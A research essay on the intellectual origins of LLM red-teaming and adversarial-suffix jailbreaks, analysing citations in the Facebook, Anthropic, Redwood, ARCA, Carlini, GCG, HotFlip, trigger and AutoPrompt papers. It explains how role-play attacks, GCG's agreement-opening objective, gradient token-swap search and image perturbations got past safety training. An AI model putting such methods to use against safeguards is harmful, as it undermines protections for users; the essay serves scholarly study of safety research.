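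They trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked paid workers on a crowdsourcing site to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They retrained the classifier on those messages and sent the workers back to attack the new version. Workers could score up to five points a session, and their average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

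The team trained another classifier on the same number of offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool one, to check that the attacks were responsible. This classifier had an F1 score of 42 on the messages from all three rounds of attack, while the one trained on attacks had a score of 68. The adversarial messages contained less swearing and more negation and figurative language. The workers' average score went back up to 2.89 when they could see part of a conversation and reply to it, because a reply can be cruel in context without containing an offensive word.

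Dinan and colleagues credit the name and strategy of this loop to a 2016 paper on secure programming, which Andrew Ruef and others presented at a computer security conference. Allyson Ettinger and others adapted the strategy for language systems in 2017, with one team building a system and another writing sentences to break it. Dinan and colleagues replaced the teams with crowdworkers and added the repair step. The loop also resembles the adversarial training that Mądry and others used on image classifiers, but Dinan and colleagues don't credit it to that work.

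They mention image classifiers only to contrast the algorithms used to find failures in them with their own use of people, and to say that those algorithms are harder to apply to language because a small edit can change what a sentence means. Only one of their references, a paper on adversarial patches, is about attacking image classifiers. The "Goodfellow" paper in their list is the one on generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other to produce realistic data. Someone classifying the references by surname and year could easily mistake it for the paper on adversarial examples.

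So computer security did supply a component, which slightly strengthens the security version of the fourth account. But that component is a way of organising the work, and it reached red-teaming through language research.

A year later, two of the same researchers helped apply the method to chatbots in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the earlier loop had tested only a filter, on messages written entirely by people. They asked crowdworkers to hold a natural conversation with a chatbot while trying to goad it into saying something unsafe. The workers marked each of the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe, and other workers checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages.

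Training on the new data improved the filter. On a set of difficult conversations, human judges found 55% of the replies from Facebook's unfiltered chatbot acceptable, compared with 78.2% with the 2019 filter and 94.4% with one trained on the new data as well. Xu and colleagues also found that workers were better at attacking the chatbot when the instructions suggested open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing, and that they improved with practice, both within a conversation and from one task to the next.

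By 2020, Facebook's researchers had put together all the main parts of human red-teaming: paid attackers, a live chatbot, labels for its replies, and a safety measure trained on the results. They did this to keep chatbots from being offensive, and didn't present it as alignment research.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Ganguli and colleagues used the same arrangement on a larger scale. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message and gave the company data for training a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would find less harmful. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks.

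The assistant came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to show it the format
- a prompted model, with 14 sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless
- a model with rejection sampling, which drafted 16 replies and offered the two that the preference model rated least harmful
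- a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the team trained to write replies that the preference model would rate highly.

The main finding is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made no clear difference for the other models. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at any size, though often because they were evasive. The 14 sample conversations did not significantly protect models, which surprised the team because earlier tests had suggested they would.

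The finding about RLHF and size is weaker than it sounds, because it appears in harmlessness scores from the same preference model that RLHF had trained the assistant to score well on. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any type. Those ratings were also hard to verify. Three reviewers rated a sample of the attacks on the same five-point scale, and agreement among them and the worker who had made the attack was only 0.32 after correcting for chance.

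Ganguli and colleagues are unusually explicit about the sources of their method. They write that, apart from Anthropic's own earlier work, their approach is most similar to two projects in which crowdworkers tried to get offensive replies from dialogue systems. One produced the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, and the other was Google's work on its chatbot LaMDA. They also say they were "heavily inspired by" research on adversarial testing of language classifiers, and cite the 2019 Facebook paper as part of it. Like Xu and colleagues, they gave workers a short list of example topics and steered them away from obvious swearing.

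They also say that the published literature on red-teaming often left them unsure how to proceed, so they interviewed professionals in trust and safety, the part of a technology company that handles abusive content. The advice was mainly about protecting the workers, and the bibliography reflects this advice. Ten of the 61 references concern content moderation, crowdwork or the measurement of people's moods, while at most two concern attacks on images. One of the ten is a study of whether playing Tetris reduces flashbacks after trauma.

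Those two are Szegedy's paper and a review covering images, graphs and text. Ganguli and colleagues cite them to say that such adversarial examples often seem arbitrary and unintelligible to people and are "a different kind of attack". DeepMind's earlier paper drew nearly the same contrast. The similarity may be due to Ethan Perez, an author of both papers, whom the Anthropic paper lists among those who contributed to its framing.

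Alignment research did supply one component, the method of choosing between two replies and training a preference model on those choices. This method follows Anthropic's earlier papers on training assistants and a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others on learning from human preferences. It is a way to record attacks and learn from them, but it doesn't cover how to attack.

The paper also describes an early use of role-play, a method that chatbot users later made famous. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. They called such requests "roleplay attacks" and noted that the released dataset contained none. People at an AI company therefore knew that role-play could get round safety training before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT's users seem unlikely to have learned it from the paper, which mentions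 it in a few sentences in a section on limitations.

### Adversarial training at Redwood

The Redwood project seems to owe the most to image research, because its paper has "adversarial training" in the title. Ziegler and colleagues were interested in situations where a single failure by a powerful AI system could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in, they chose a system that continues short stories, and they counted any continuation in which a character gets hurt as a catastrophe. A language model wrote the continuations, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to involve an injury.

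The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier mistook for safe. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its injury score.

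The retraining roughly doubled the time it took to find a new failure. Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average against the original classifier and 26 against the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Retraining didn't worsen performance on ordinary stories, where every version of the classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 injurious passages. But failures remained after training, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant ones than the contractors had.

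Ziegler and colleagues credit adversarial training partly to image research. When they introduce the technique, they cite three sources together: the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, a 2019 post by Paul Christiano, and a 2021 post by Evan Hubinger on an alignment forum. The Goodfellow paper is the oldest by more than four years. Christiano also proposed the Redwood project. The technique probably came from image research, and alignment researchers supplied the reason for trying it on this problem.

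Most of Redwood's other citations of image papers mark differences from its own work. Four of these papers illustrate the usual practice of limiting how far an attacker may alter a picture. Redwood set no such limit, and on this point it cites another image paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). Christiano, Goodfellow and Carlini were among its authors, so the alignment community and image researchers were already working together on attacks by 2018. That paper could fairly be counted as a second, smaller influence on Redwood's work.

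The practical side of the project came from language research. Ziegler and colleagues say their reliance on human attackers most resembles the loop in the 2019 Facebook paper. They credit the highlighting of influential words to a tool that Eric Wallace and others built to help people write trick questions for question-answering systems. The highlighting uses the gradient of the classifier's output, so a little gradient information entered the red-teaming, but people still did the writing. Ziegler and colleagues had tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker, and they point to DeepMind's use of reinforcement learning as something to build on.

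### How much did red-teaming owe to dialogue research?

The use of red-teaming to find failures in language models began largely apart from image research. The researchers all knew the image literature, and DeepMind and Anthropic both cited it and explained why they were doing something different. Those explanations are stronger evidence of separate origins than missing citations would be, since missing citations could be oversights. The exception is retraining a model on the failures found. Redwood took that step partly from image research, while Facebook had arrived at much the same procedure through secure programming.

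Image research may also have influenced these teams in ways that citations don't show. They all describe their work as "adversarial", and Dinan and colleagues remarked in 2019 that adversarial training was "a hot topic" in machine learning. Robustness research had done a lot to make it one, and could have encouraged people in other fields to attack their own systems even if it didn't provide their methods.

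Anthropic's paper drew on dialogue research more than DeepMind's or Redwood's did. It used Facebook's basic task with larger models, more attackers and better care for the workers. DeepMind's paper took its problem, its judge and its human benchmark from dialogue research, but its attack depended most on a language model fluent enough to write the questions, which came from general work on language modelling. For Redwood's paper, dialogue research provided the closest precedent for the human attacks, and image research provided part of the reason to expect that retraining would help.

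This weakens the claim that the alignment community originated red-teaming. Alignment researchers took over an existing practice, gave it a lasting name, and applied it to much larger models, including some trained with RLHF. It is also unclear whether all three papers belong to alignment research. Ziegler and colleagues write about aligning powerful AI, and Anthropic's alignment group helped create the Anthropic dataset, but the DeepMind paper is mostly about insults, leaked data and other harms to chatbot users. If the DeepMind paper does count, the alignment community's best claim to a new method of attack is DeepMind's, in which a pretrained language model writes readable attacks on another model and learns from the ones that work.

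## What did the adversarial suffix papers of 2023 cite?

In three papers from 2023, researchers went from text attacks on unguarded language models to automatic jailbreaks of commercial chatbots. In March, *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) presented ARCA, a program that searches for prompts that produce unwelcome output, such as an inoffensive prompt that a model continues with something offensive. ARCA was tested on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which had no safety training, so the prompts it found weren't jailbreaks. In June, Carlini and colleagues tried ARCA and another text attack on a chatbot with safety training, and mostly failed. In July, Zou and colleagues succeeded at this with GCG.

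| Paper and version | All references | Image-domain robustness | Text attacks and prompt search | Alignment training and theory | Alignment-community red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, March 2023 | 60 | 3 | 7–9 | 2 | 2 |
| Carlini and colleagues, a later revision of the June 2023 paper | 55 | 7 | 6 | 8–9 | 0 |
| Zou and colleagues, December 2023 | 49 | 14 | 11–13 | 9 | 0 |

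The table gives ranges because some works are borderline. Those in the text column are about either controlling what a model writes or "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers that take the place of words. The one in the alignment column is about training models to follow instructions. Most of the remaining references describe models, datasets or known failings of language models. Nineteen of the 55 works on Carlini's list are about models or datasets, partly because the team attacked several systems, each with several components.

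Image research makes up 5% of the first list, 13% of the second and 29% of the third. Redwood's paper had the highest share among the red-teaming papers of 2022, at 15% to 20%.

These shares depend on what counts as image research. A narrow rule leaves out works that also tested malware detectors, such as a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and others that is often cited as a founding work on adversarial examples. Under this rule, Carlini's share falls to 9% (5 works) and Zou's to 24% (12). A broad rule adds attacks on speech recognition and malware detection, a study of randomised defences and work on proving that a network is safe. It also adds Carlini's paper to the image works on Zou's list, because that paper showed that altered pictures can fool chatbots. Under the broad rule, Carlini's share rises to 18% (10 works) and Zou's to 37% (18). The share for Jones and colleagues is 5% under either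 rule.

The GCG paper cites a lot of image research by any count, but it is less clear whether it cites more image research than text research. It cites 11 to 13 text works, or nine if only outright attacks count, which overlaps with the range for images. Which field mattered more can be settled only by looking at how the paper uses each work.

In the ARCA paper, Jones and colleagues cite their three image papers in one short related-work paragraph, which ends by explaining how their problem differs. They credit parts of their method to text attacks. ARCA ranks possible tokens with a quick approximation before checking the best ones exactly, an approach they say follows two earlier text attacks. Its term for rewarding fluent prompts comes from the paper on GBDA, another text attack, and they use GBDA and AutoPrompt as baselines.

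### What image research did for GCG

The GCG paper cites 13 of the 14 image works in its related work section, and seven of those also appear in the introduction. It cites the other one in a discussion of the results. It cites none of them in the section that explains the method.

A 2017 paper by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and others showed that a single perturbation could make a classifier mislabel many pictures. Zou and colleagues cite it along with two papers on universal attacks against speech systems and one on universal attacks against language models. GCG suffixes are universal in the same sense, but Zou and colleagues don't say they got the idea from any of these four papers.

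Zou and colleagues cite Szegedy's and Papernot's work for the discovery that attacks transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model often fools others. They cite two more image papers for possible explanations. In one, classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change can disrupt. In this account, models trained on similar data share weaknesses because they learn many of the same patterns. Zou and colleagues suggest that this might also explain some universal attacks.

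Zou and colleagues also use image research to interpret their results. GPT-3.5 was much easier to attack than Claude 2, possibly because the team had tuned its suffixes on Vicuna, whose developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies. The difference therefore may not show that Anthropic's training was better. They say research on images had established that attacks transfer especially well between a model and another trained on its outputs, and they propose testing this explanation by training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4. They cite no source for the image finding, so a count of references would miss this influence.

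Their evidence on transfer between language models is weaker than they suggest. They report that about half of a set of ARCA prompts transferred from GPT-2 to a version of GPT-3. But Jones and colleagues found that GPT-3 produced the same first token for half of 100 prompts, and a toxic reply for only a fifth of them.

Most of the other citations of image research are about defence. When Zou and colleagues attacked Claude through its chat interface, a filter seemed to block some requests before the model answered. They write that image researchers had tried such detectors and that these had "universally failed", citing a 2017 paper in which Carlini and David Wagner got past ten of them. An attacker only has to fool the detector and the model together.

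Zou and colleagues base a broader argument on three defences for image classifiers, including the adversarial training of Mądry and others. They write that developers almost never use these defences because they are slow, make the classifier worse at ordinary pictures and usually protect it only against a narrowly defined attack. If language models follow the same pattern, repairing them after training may not work, and Zou and colleagues think developers should consider fundamentally different approaches. Even so, they end by recommending that researchers try adversarial training on language models, because it is the most effective known way to make a model robust. They ask whether a language model could go through it without losing its abilities.

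Under the six codes, all of this is background or contrast, but "background" understates its influence. The authors drew on image research for most of their expectations about what would happen after GCG, including which defences would fail and why. It also gave them a reason to regard the attack as the start of a long contest rather than a bug that a company could fix. They admit that the lower success rates against newer models are some evidence against their expectations.

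The image account needs more than this, since it predicts that the suffix papers will credit image research with working parts. Zou and colleagues say that GCG has three key elements, all of which had existed in very similar forms:

- The aim is to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. They credit this to Wei's and Carlini's papers and to people who wrote jailbreaks by hand.
- The search is a modified version of AutoPrompt's, a text attack with its own ancestry.
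- The tuning uses many requests and several models at once. They name no source for this when they introduce it, although the related work section mentions universal attacks on images, sound and text.

The third element is the most likely to have come from image research, but text research has an equally close precedent, and the authors don't single out either as the source.

The first element has a less obvious link to image research. Carlini and colleagues found, in attacks with altered pictures, that an attacker often needed to control only the first token of a reply. This was one of the things Zou and colleagues took from their work. In text, however, a suffix that forces only the first word can make the model disregard the request altogether, so Zou and colleagues aimed for an opening that also repeated the request. Under the broad rule, this is the only image citation in the method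 section, and it supplies a component of the method.

### Safety training as the target

Seven of the nine alignment works on the GCG list describe the kind of training the suffix has to defeat, which teaches a model to behave as people want. They include Christiano's 2017 paper on human preferences, OpenAI's work on following instructions and two papers from Anthropic. Another, the 2021 paper on ethical judgements that Steinhardt co-wrote, is background.

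The ninth paper comes closest to a theory of the attack. In 2023, Yotam Wolf and others argued that if training makes a bad behaviour less likely without removing it, some prompt will still bring it out. Zou and colleagues say their results are consistent with this idea, but they mention it after the results and not in the method. The argument implies only that such prompts exist and gives no way to find them.

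Zou and colleagues wrote example test requests themselves and had a language model without safety training produce more, rather than taking requests from alignment research.

Carlini and colleagues cite three or four alignment papers to describe the training they attack. They cite five other works, by Nick Bostrom, Joe Carlsmith, Richard Ngo, Stuart Russell, and Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, in a single sentence of the introduction. There they write that if alignment is needed to prevent an existential risk, as some alignment researchers believe, an attack that undoes it would be devastating. For readers who doubt this, they add that today's models already face practical security risks.

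These five works make up more than half of Carlini's alignment references. The paper cites them to support a claim about why the subject matters, but doesn't commit to that claim. The totals for the two fields are close, with eight or nine alignment works and seven image works, but the experiments suggest that the paper did not draw on them equally.

### The experiment that joined the fields

Carlini and colleagues tested whether safety training would hold up against an attacker who searched systematically for its weak points. The attacker had to make a model produce a particular toxic phrase, one to three tokens long, during an otherwise harmless conversation. The phrases came from the ARCA paper. The test was crude because it counted any reply containing the phrase as a success, including one in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was kidding.

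The task was harder than the one Jones and colleagues had designed ARCA for. They had let the attacker control every word up to the model's output, or at least the words just before it. A chat program inserts its own marker between the user's message and the reply, so the attacker has to influence the output with words that are further from it.

When the attacker's tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, 61% against LLaMA (a chat model without safety training) and 8% against Vicuna (which had safety training). GBDA's rates were 16%, 10% and 1%. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time against LLaMA and 6% against Vicuna. Safety training can't explain the failure against LLaMA, so the attack itself must have been weak, and the low rates against Vicuna may not be due to safety training either.

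The team tested this suspicion with a method from robustness research. In 2022, Roland Zimmermann and others, including Carlini, had proposed testing attacks on cases where an adversarial example is known to exist. If the attack can't find one, the attack is at fault, not the target. A 2023 paper that Carlini also co-wrote supplied the specific procedure.

To apply the method to text, the researchers took many fragments from Wikipedia that GPT-2 almost always continues in the same way. For example, it nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but it may close a bracket instead if the earlier text opened one. The researchers tried up to a million strings at a time in front of these fragments to find outputs with a probability of about one in a million. They then tested whether each attack could find any string that produced the same rare output.

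Brute force solved every case, because the researchers had used it to build the test. ARCA solved 11.1% when it could change the same number of tokens, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many. GBDA solved 3.1% and 9.5%, respectively. The researchers could run this test only on GPT-2, and the rare outputs weren't toxic. The test therefore shows that the attacks miss solutions, but not that there were any for Vicuna.

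To test models with safety training, the team used pictures. Some chatbots convert a picture into the same kind of internal numbers that represent words, then pass those numbers to the language model. The researchers started with a picture of random noise and used gradients to adjust its pixels until the model produced the toxic phrase. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4.

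The pixel changes were small. Their average size, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the other models. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the rest, but by these figures the factor is about three to five.

MiniGPT-4 is the most useful comparison because its developers connected an image-reading component to Vicuna without changing Vicuna itself. The text attacks had mostly failed against Vicuna, but the attack succeeded when it came through an image.

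From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might make a safety-trained model produce harmful output. They gave two reasons: the models were vulnerable when an attacker could freely adjust their internal inputs, and existing text attacks missed solutions that were known to exist. The first reason gives only limited support, because a picture can produce combinations of numbers that don't correspond to any words. The success of the picture attacks therefore didn't guarantee that a successful text existed. Zou and colleagues later found that soft prompts had the same limitation: they made a model easy to attack, but they usually have no equivalent in actual tokens.

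The conjecture was nevertheless right. A month later, GCG got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, got it to comply with 95 in the same test, so a new search algorithm was hardly necessary for Vicuna once the attacker had a better objective. Carlini and colleagues had required the model to produce a particular toxic phrase, whereas Zou and colleagues wanted it to start by agreeing and counted any real attempt to carry out the request as a success.

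The search made more difference on harder tasks. When the model had to produce an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna, and AutoPrompt 25%. Against Llama 2, a single GCG suffix worked on 84% of new requests, and a single AutoPrompt suffix on 35%. So GCG's success came partly from a text search and partly from an aim taken from handwritten jailbreaks and the picture experiments.

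Carlini and his co-authors write that their picture attack "directly follows the standard methodology" for image models, which is not very surprising, since the attack was on pictures. That sentence has no citation, so a coder who looked only for citations in the method section would miss the most obvious borrowing in the paper. For the text half of the paper, they took their attacks from language research and their way of checking those attacks from robustness research.

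### The missing red-teaming papers

Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues cite any of the red-teaming papers that DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood published in 2022. Carlini and colleagues do cite a different 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and others, about how hard it is to predict what large models will be able to do.

Both teams knew of the ARCA paper, in which Jones and colleagues cite the DeepMind and Redwood papers and call DeepMind's the closest comparable work to their own. They say DeepMind's method produces more natural prompts, while ARCA needs much less computing and can find rarer behaviour. Carlini and colleagues describe the ARCA paper as the prior work closest to their goal, and they thank Erik Jones, its first author, for comments on a draft. It is hard to believe that nobody on either team had come across red-teaming with language models.

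Lack of space is a poor explanation for the relevant work missing from the GCG paper, though a defender of the red-teaming account could object that papers often leave out relevant work, especially when the related work section is short. The GCG paper's related work section covers alignment training, adversarial examples and prompt optimisation at some length, and it cites three papers on attacking speech systems. Jones and colleagues cited both red-teaming papers in about a page of related work.

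The objection is stronger for Carlini's paper, which has a background section but no separate related-work section. Still, Carlini and his coauthors cite plenty of sources, including a newspaper article about an app that helps blind people, which they use to illustrate why someone would want a chatbot to describe pictures.

Both papers also omit a red-teaming citation where one would have been natural. Carlini and colleagues end by remarking that almost all methods of measuring harmlessness rely on test cases designed by people, but they cite no examples. They could have cited Anthropic's 2022 paper as an obvious example and DeepMind's as an obvious exception. Zou and colleagues write that one of their two tests "resembles a red-teaming exercise", also without a citation. They made their requests by showing a language model a few examples and asking for more, which resembles one of DeepMind's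 methods. The resemblance proves little, because people had been using language models this way since GPT-3.

The reference lists that omit red-teaming come from revised versions, so both teams had a chance to add anything they or their readers thought was missing. The most likely explanation is that they didn't see red-teaming as part of their problem. They wanted to find any input that broke the model, however strange, whereas DeepMind wanted questions that an ordinary user might ask. They may also have left it out from habit, since researchers tend to cite the fields they know best.

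Zou and colleagues cite some alignment papers that involve red-teaming, including Anthropic's on training a helpful and harmless assistant. These papers describe paying people to attack a model and using the results to train it, but Zou and colleagues cite them for their training methods.

A missing citation is weak evidence, as the study of genetics papers showed. The case against the red-teaming account of GCG rests more on the origins that Zou and colleagues do give for its parts. They trace the aim to jailbreaks and Carlini's experiments, and the search to AutoPrompt. That leaves only the tuning across many requests and models, and none of the 2022 red-teaming papers describes an attempt to build one input that would work on all of them. Red-teaming could still have influenced GCG indirectly, because Zou and colleagues modelled their attack setting partly on Wei's, and Wei's main test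 requests came largely from red-teaming work. If so, it gave them an idea of which replies a model ought to refuse, but not a method for eliciting those replies.

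## Did the text attacks behind suffix search come from image research?

GCG's search is a modified version of AutoPrompt's, so its immediate source is natural language processing. But AutoPrompt's search came from an earlier text attack, which in turn took its search from an even earlier one. If the oldest of these papers credits image research for the search, then the method began there and reached GCG through language research.

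The line has three papers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, fooled text classifiers by changing single characters. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that would fool a model whatever text came with them. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used a similar search to find out what language models know. Zou and his co-authors also compared GCG with two programs from outside this line: GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* by Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), and PEZ, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* by Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023).

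| Paper and date first posted | All references | Image-domain robustness | Text attacks and prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, December 2017 | 18 | 5 | 6–8 |
| Universal triggers, August 2019 | 37 | 3–4 | 13–15 |
| AutoPrompt, October 2020 | 31 | 0 | 1–2 |
| GBDA, April 2021 | 38 | 4–5 | 15 |
| PEZ, February 2023 | 36 | 0–1 | 5–10 |

The ranges cover borderline works, such as early attacks on spam filters and research on soft prompts. The HotFlip list comes from a 2018 revision, and the AutoPrompt list comes from a version corrected after the conference. PEZ's list has 37 entries, but one paper appears twice.

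Image research makes up 28% of HotFlip's references, about 10% of the trigger paper's, none of AutoPrompt's and 29% of the GCG paper's. A coder who traced GCG's search back only as far as AutoPrompt would find no sign of image research.

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads a news story one character at a time and assigns it to one of four subjects. Their program, which could alter up to 10% of a story's characters, made the classifier assign a wrong subject, with at least 90% confidence, to more than nine stories in ten. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

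Changing whole words was much harder, because a different word often changes a sentence's meaning. The team therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under these rules, it could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 of the sentences the classifier had got right, or 2%. According to Zou and colleagues, this constraint held back text attacks until researchers turned to chatbots.

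HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, cites five image papers for different purposes. It takes its definition of an adversarial example from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and others, which it also credits with adversarial training. Ebrahimi and colleagues used adversarial training on their own classifier and cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%. They mention the projected gradient method of Mądry and others as one of the best defences for image classifiers. They also cite a 2017 image attack by Carlini and Wagner, which had shown that a strong attack can break a model trained against weaker ones, because their own retrained classifier had the same weakness. Image research therefore supplied part of HotFlip's defence, but the paper cites no source for the formula that determines which character to change.

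They also point out that attacks on machine learning are older than the interest in neural networks. Nilesh Dalvi and others attacked spam filters in 2004, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek did so in 2005. Szegedy's paper on adversarial examples in neural networks came out in 2013. Lowd, who later co-wrote the HotFlip paper, had been working on attacks well before image classifiers became the usual target.

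### How a gradient chooses a word

HotFlip's formula is the basis of the search in GCG. A neural network first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Let v_a be the embedding of the current token a, let L be the loss, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. If the embedding changes by a small amount d, calculus gives

L(v_a + d) ≈ L(v_a) + d · g,

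where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Replacing token a with token b changes the embedding by v_b − v_a, so

change in loss ≈ (v_b − v_a) · g.

This is called a first-order estimate because it assumes the slope of the loss stays constant. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote it using one-hot vectors, which represent each character as a list with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. The loss has a slope for every place in the list, and their estimate is the slope for b minus the slope for a. In a model with embeddings, the slope for b is v_b · g, so the two forms give the same number.

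Goodfellow's image attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the same approximation. There d is the change to the pixels, and the attack makes d · g as large as the limit on each pixel's change allows. An attacker working with text can't choose d freely, because every change must lead to another token. The program therefore calculates the estimate for each token in the vocabulary and ranks the tokens by it. GCG's loss measures how unlikely the reply the attacker wants is, so GCG looks for the largest fall in the loss instead of the largest rise.

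Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive when its score is above zero, and an attacker can add one word to the front of a positive review. The vocabulary is "the", "river", "lamp" and "Tuesday", none of which should affect the label. Each word is embedded as two numbers, x and y, and with the rest of the review fixed, the score is x + y².

The attacker starts with "the", whose embedding is (1, 1), so the score is 2. For simplicity, let the loss be minus the score. Its gradient at "the" is then (−1, −2). For "Tuesday", the estimate is (1 − 1) × (−1) + (−2 − 1) × (−2) = 6.

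| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0) | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| lamp | (−2, 1) | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| Tuesday | (1, −2) | +6 | −3 | 5 |

The estimate ranks "Tuesday" first, but "Tuesday" makes the classifier more confident that the review is positive. Only "lamp" changes the label. An attacker will find "lamp" by running the classifier on the two top-ranked words, but not by simply picking the first.

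The estimate is wrong because the gradient gives the slope at "the", and "Tuesday" is far away. A tenth of the way there, at (1, 0.7), the loss has risen by 0.51, close to the estimate of 0.6. The error in this example grows with the square of the distance, so it is 0.09 here and 9 at "Tuesday". An attacker changing a picture can take small steps like this and measure the gradient again after each one, but an attacker changing text can't, because there is no word a tenth of the way from "the" to "Tuesday".

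Checking every swap exactly would be reliable but slow. With ten positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 300,000 single swaps at each step. The practical solution is to use the estimate to draw up a short list, then run the model on that list and keep the best swap. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose a series of changes by adding up the estimates, without running the model on a short list.

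### One string for every input

Wallace and colleagues gave image research more credit than anyone else in this line of work. They call their triggers "a new form of universal adversarial perturbation", adapted to text, and cite Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2017 paper on images. They also cite that paper for the benefits of universal attacks, which often transfer to other models and can be used without access to the model. The previous section left open whether the idea of tuning GCG's suffixes on many requests came from images or text. These triggers are the nearest text precedent, and Wallace and colleagues themselves describe them as an adaptation of the image attack.

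The triggers worked on several kinds of model. Three words at the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. For GPT-2, the team searched for a string that would make the model write racist text, using 30 handwritten statements as target outputs. With the resulting six-token string, 63% of samples were explicitly racist, as were 58% of samples from a larger version of GPT-2. The string was close to an adversarial suffix, four years before GCG, but GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome.

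Wallace and colleagues built their search on HotFlip rather than on image attacks, which they say can't be applied directly to text because tokens are discrete. They also tested a search closer to the image attacks, which takes a small step in embedding space and then moves to the nearest real token. It converged more slowly than the search using HotFlip's estimate, so they used HotFlip's estimate in all their experiments.

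The trigger paper made two additions to HotFlip that reappear in GCG. One was to run the model on the best-ranked candidates and keep those with the lowest loss, which greatly improved the results. The paper notes that Tianxing He and James Glass had suggested something similar in a 2019 paper on getting text generators to produce egregious responses. Zou and colleagues mistakenly credit this improvement to AutoPrompt, which came a year after the triggers. The mistake is easy to make because the trigger paper explains the step in an appendix.

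The other addition was to attack several models at once. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two models and found that the resulting triggers also fooled a third. They cite no source for the averaging. Yanpei Liu and others had already built adversarial images against several classifiers together in their 2016 paper on transfer, but neither the trigger paper nor the GCG paper cites it.

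Universal attacks reached text by a second route, through some of the people who had developed them for images. Wallace and colleagues mention parallel work from 2019 by Melika Behjati and others, who built universal attacks on text classifiers. Two of Behjati's co-authors, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, had also worked on the 2017 image paper.

### AutoPrompt was not an attack

Shin and colleagues wanted to measure what language models learn from their initial training. They gave BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words, a text with a blank, and used a program to search for extra tokens that would help the model fill it correctly. RoBERTa judged the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy using the program's prompt and 85.2% using a handwritten one. On a test of facts, BERT's first guess was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method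 that used a single prompt. Most of the prompts the program found were ungrammatical, like GCG's later suffixes.

Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the triggers, and the paper credits the 2019 search as its source. The program ranks tokens with the same estimate and then checks the best ones exactly. It also looks for one set of tokens that works on every input, so by 2020 a tool for studying language models included a feature that began as an image attack.

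Shin and colleagues don't cite HotFlip in AutoPrompt, although two of them, Wallace and Singh, had built on it a year earlier. They cite the latest version of the idea instead of the original. Wen and colleagues say AutoPrompt uses HotFlip, and Zou and colleagues describe the line from HotFlip to AutoPrompt in their related work section.

Zhou and colleagues begin their history of jailbreaks with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA, which is too late to include the image paper behind the triggers. AutoPrompt's reference list doesn't include that paper either.

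### GBDA and PEZ

GBDA draws more on image research than any other program here. Image attacks could reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero on almost any task, while a leading text attack still left a news classifier with 10.6% accuracy. To narrow this gap, Guo and colleagues at Facebook tried a search based on gradients, which reduced the news classifier's accuracy to 2.5%.

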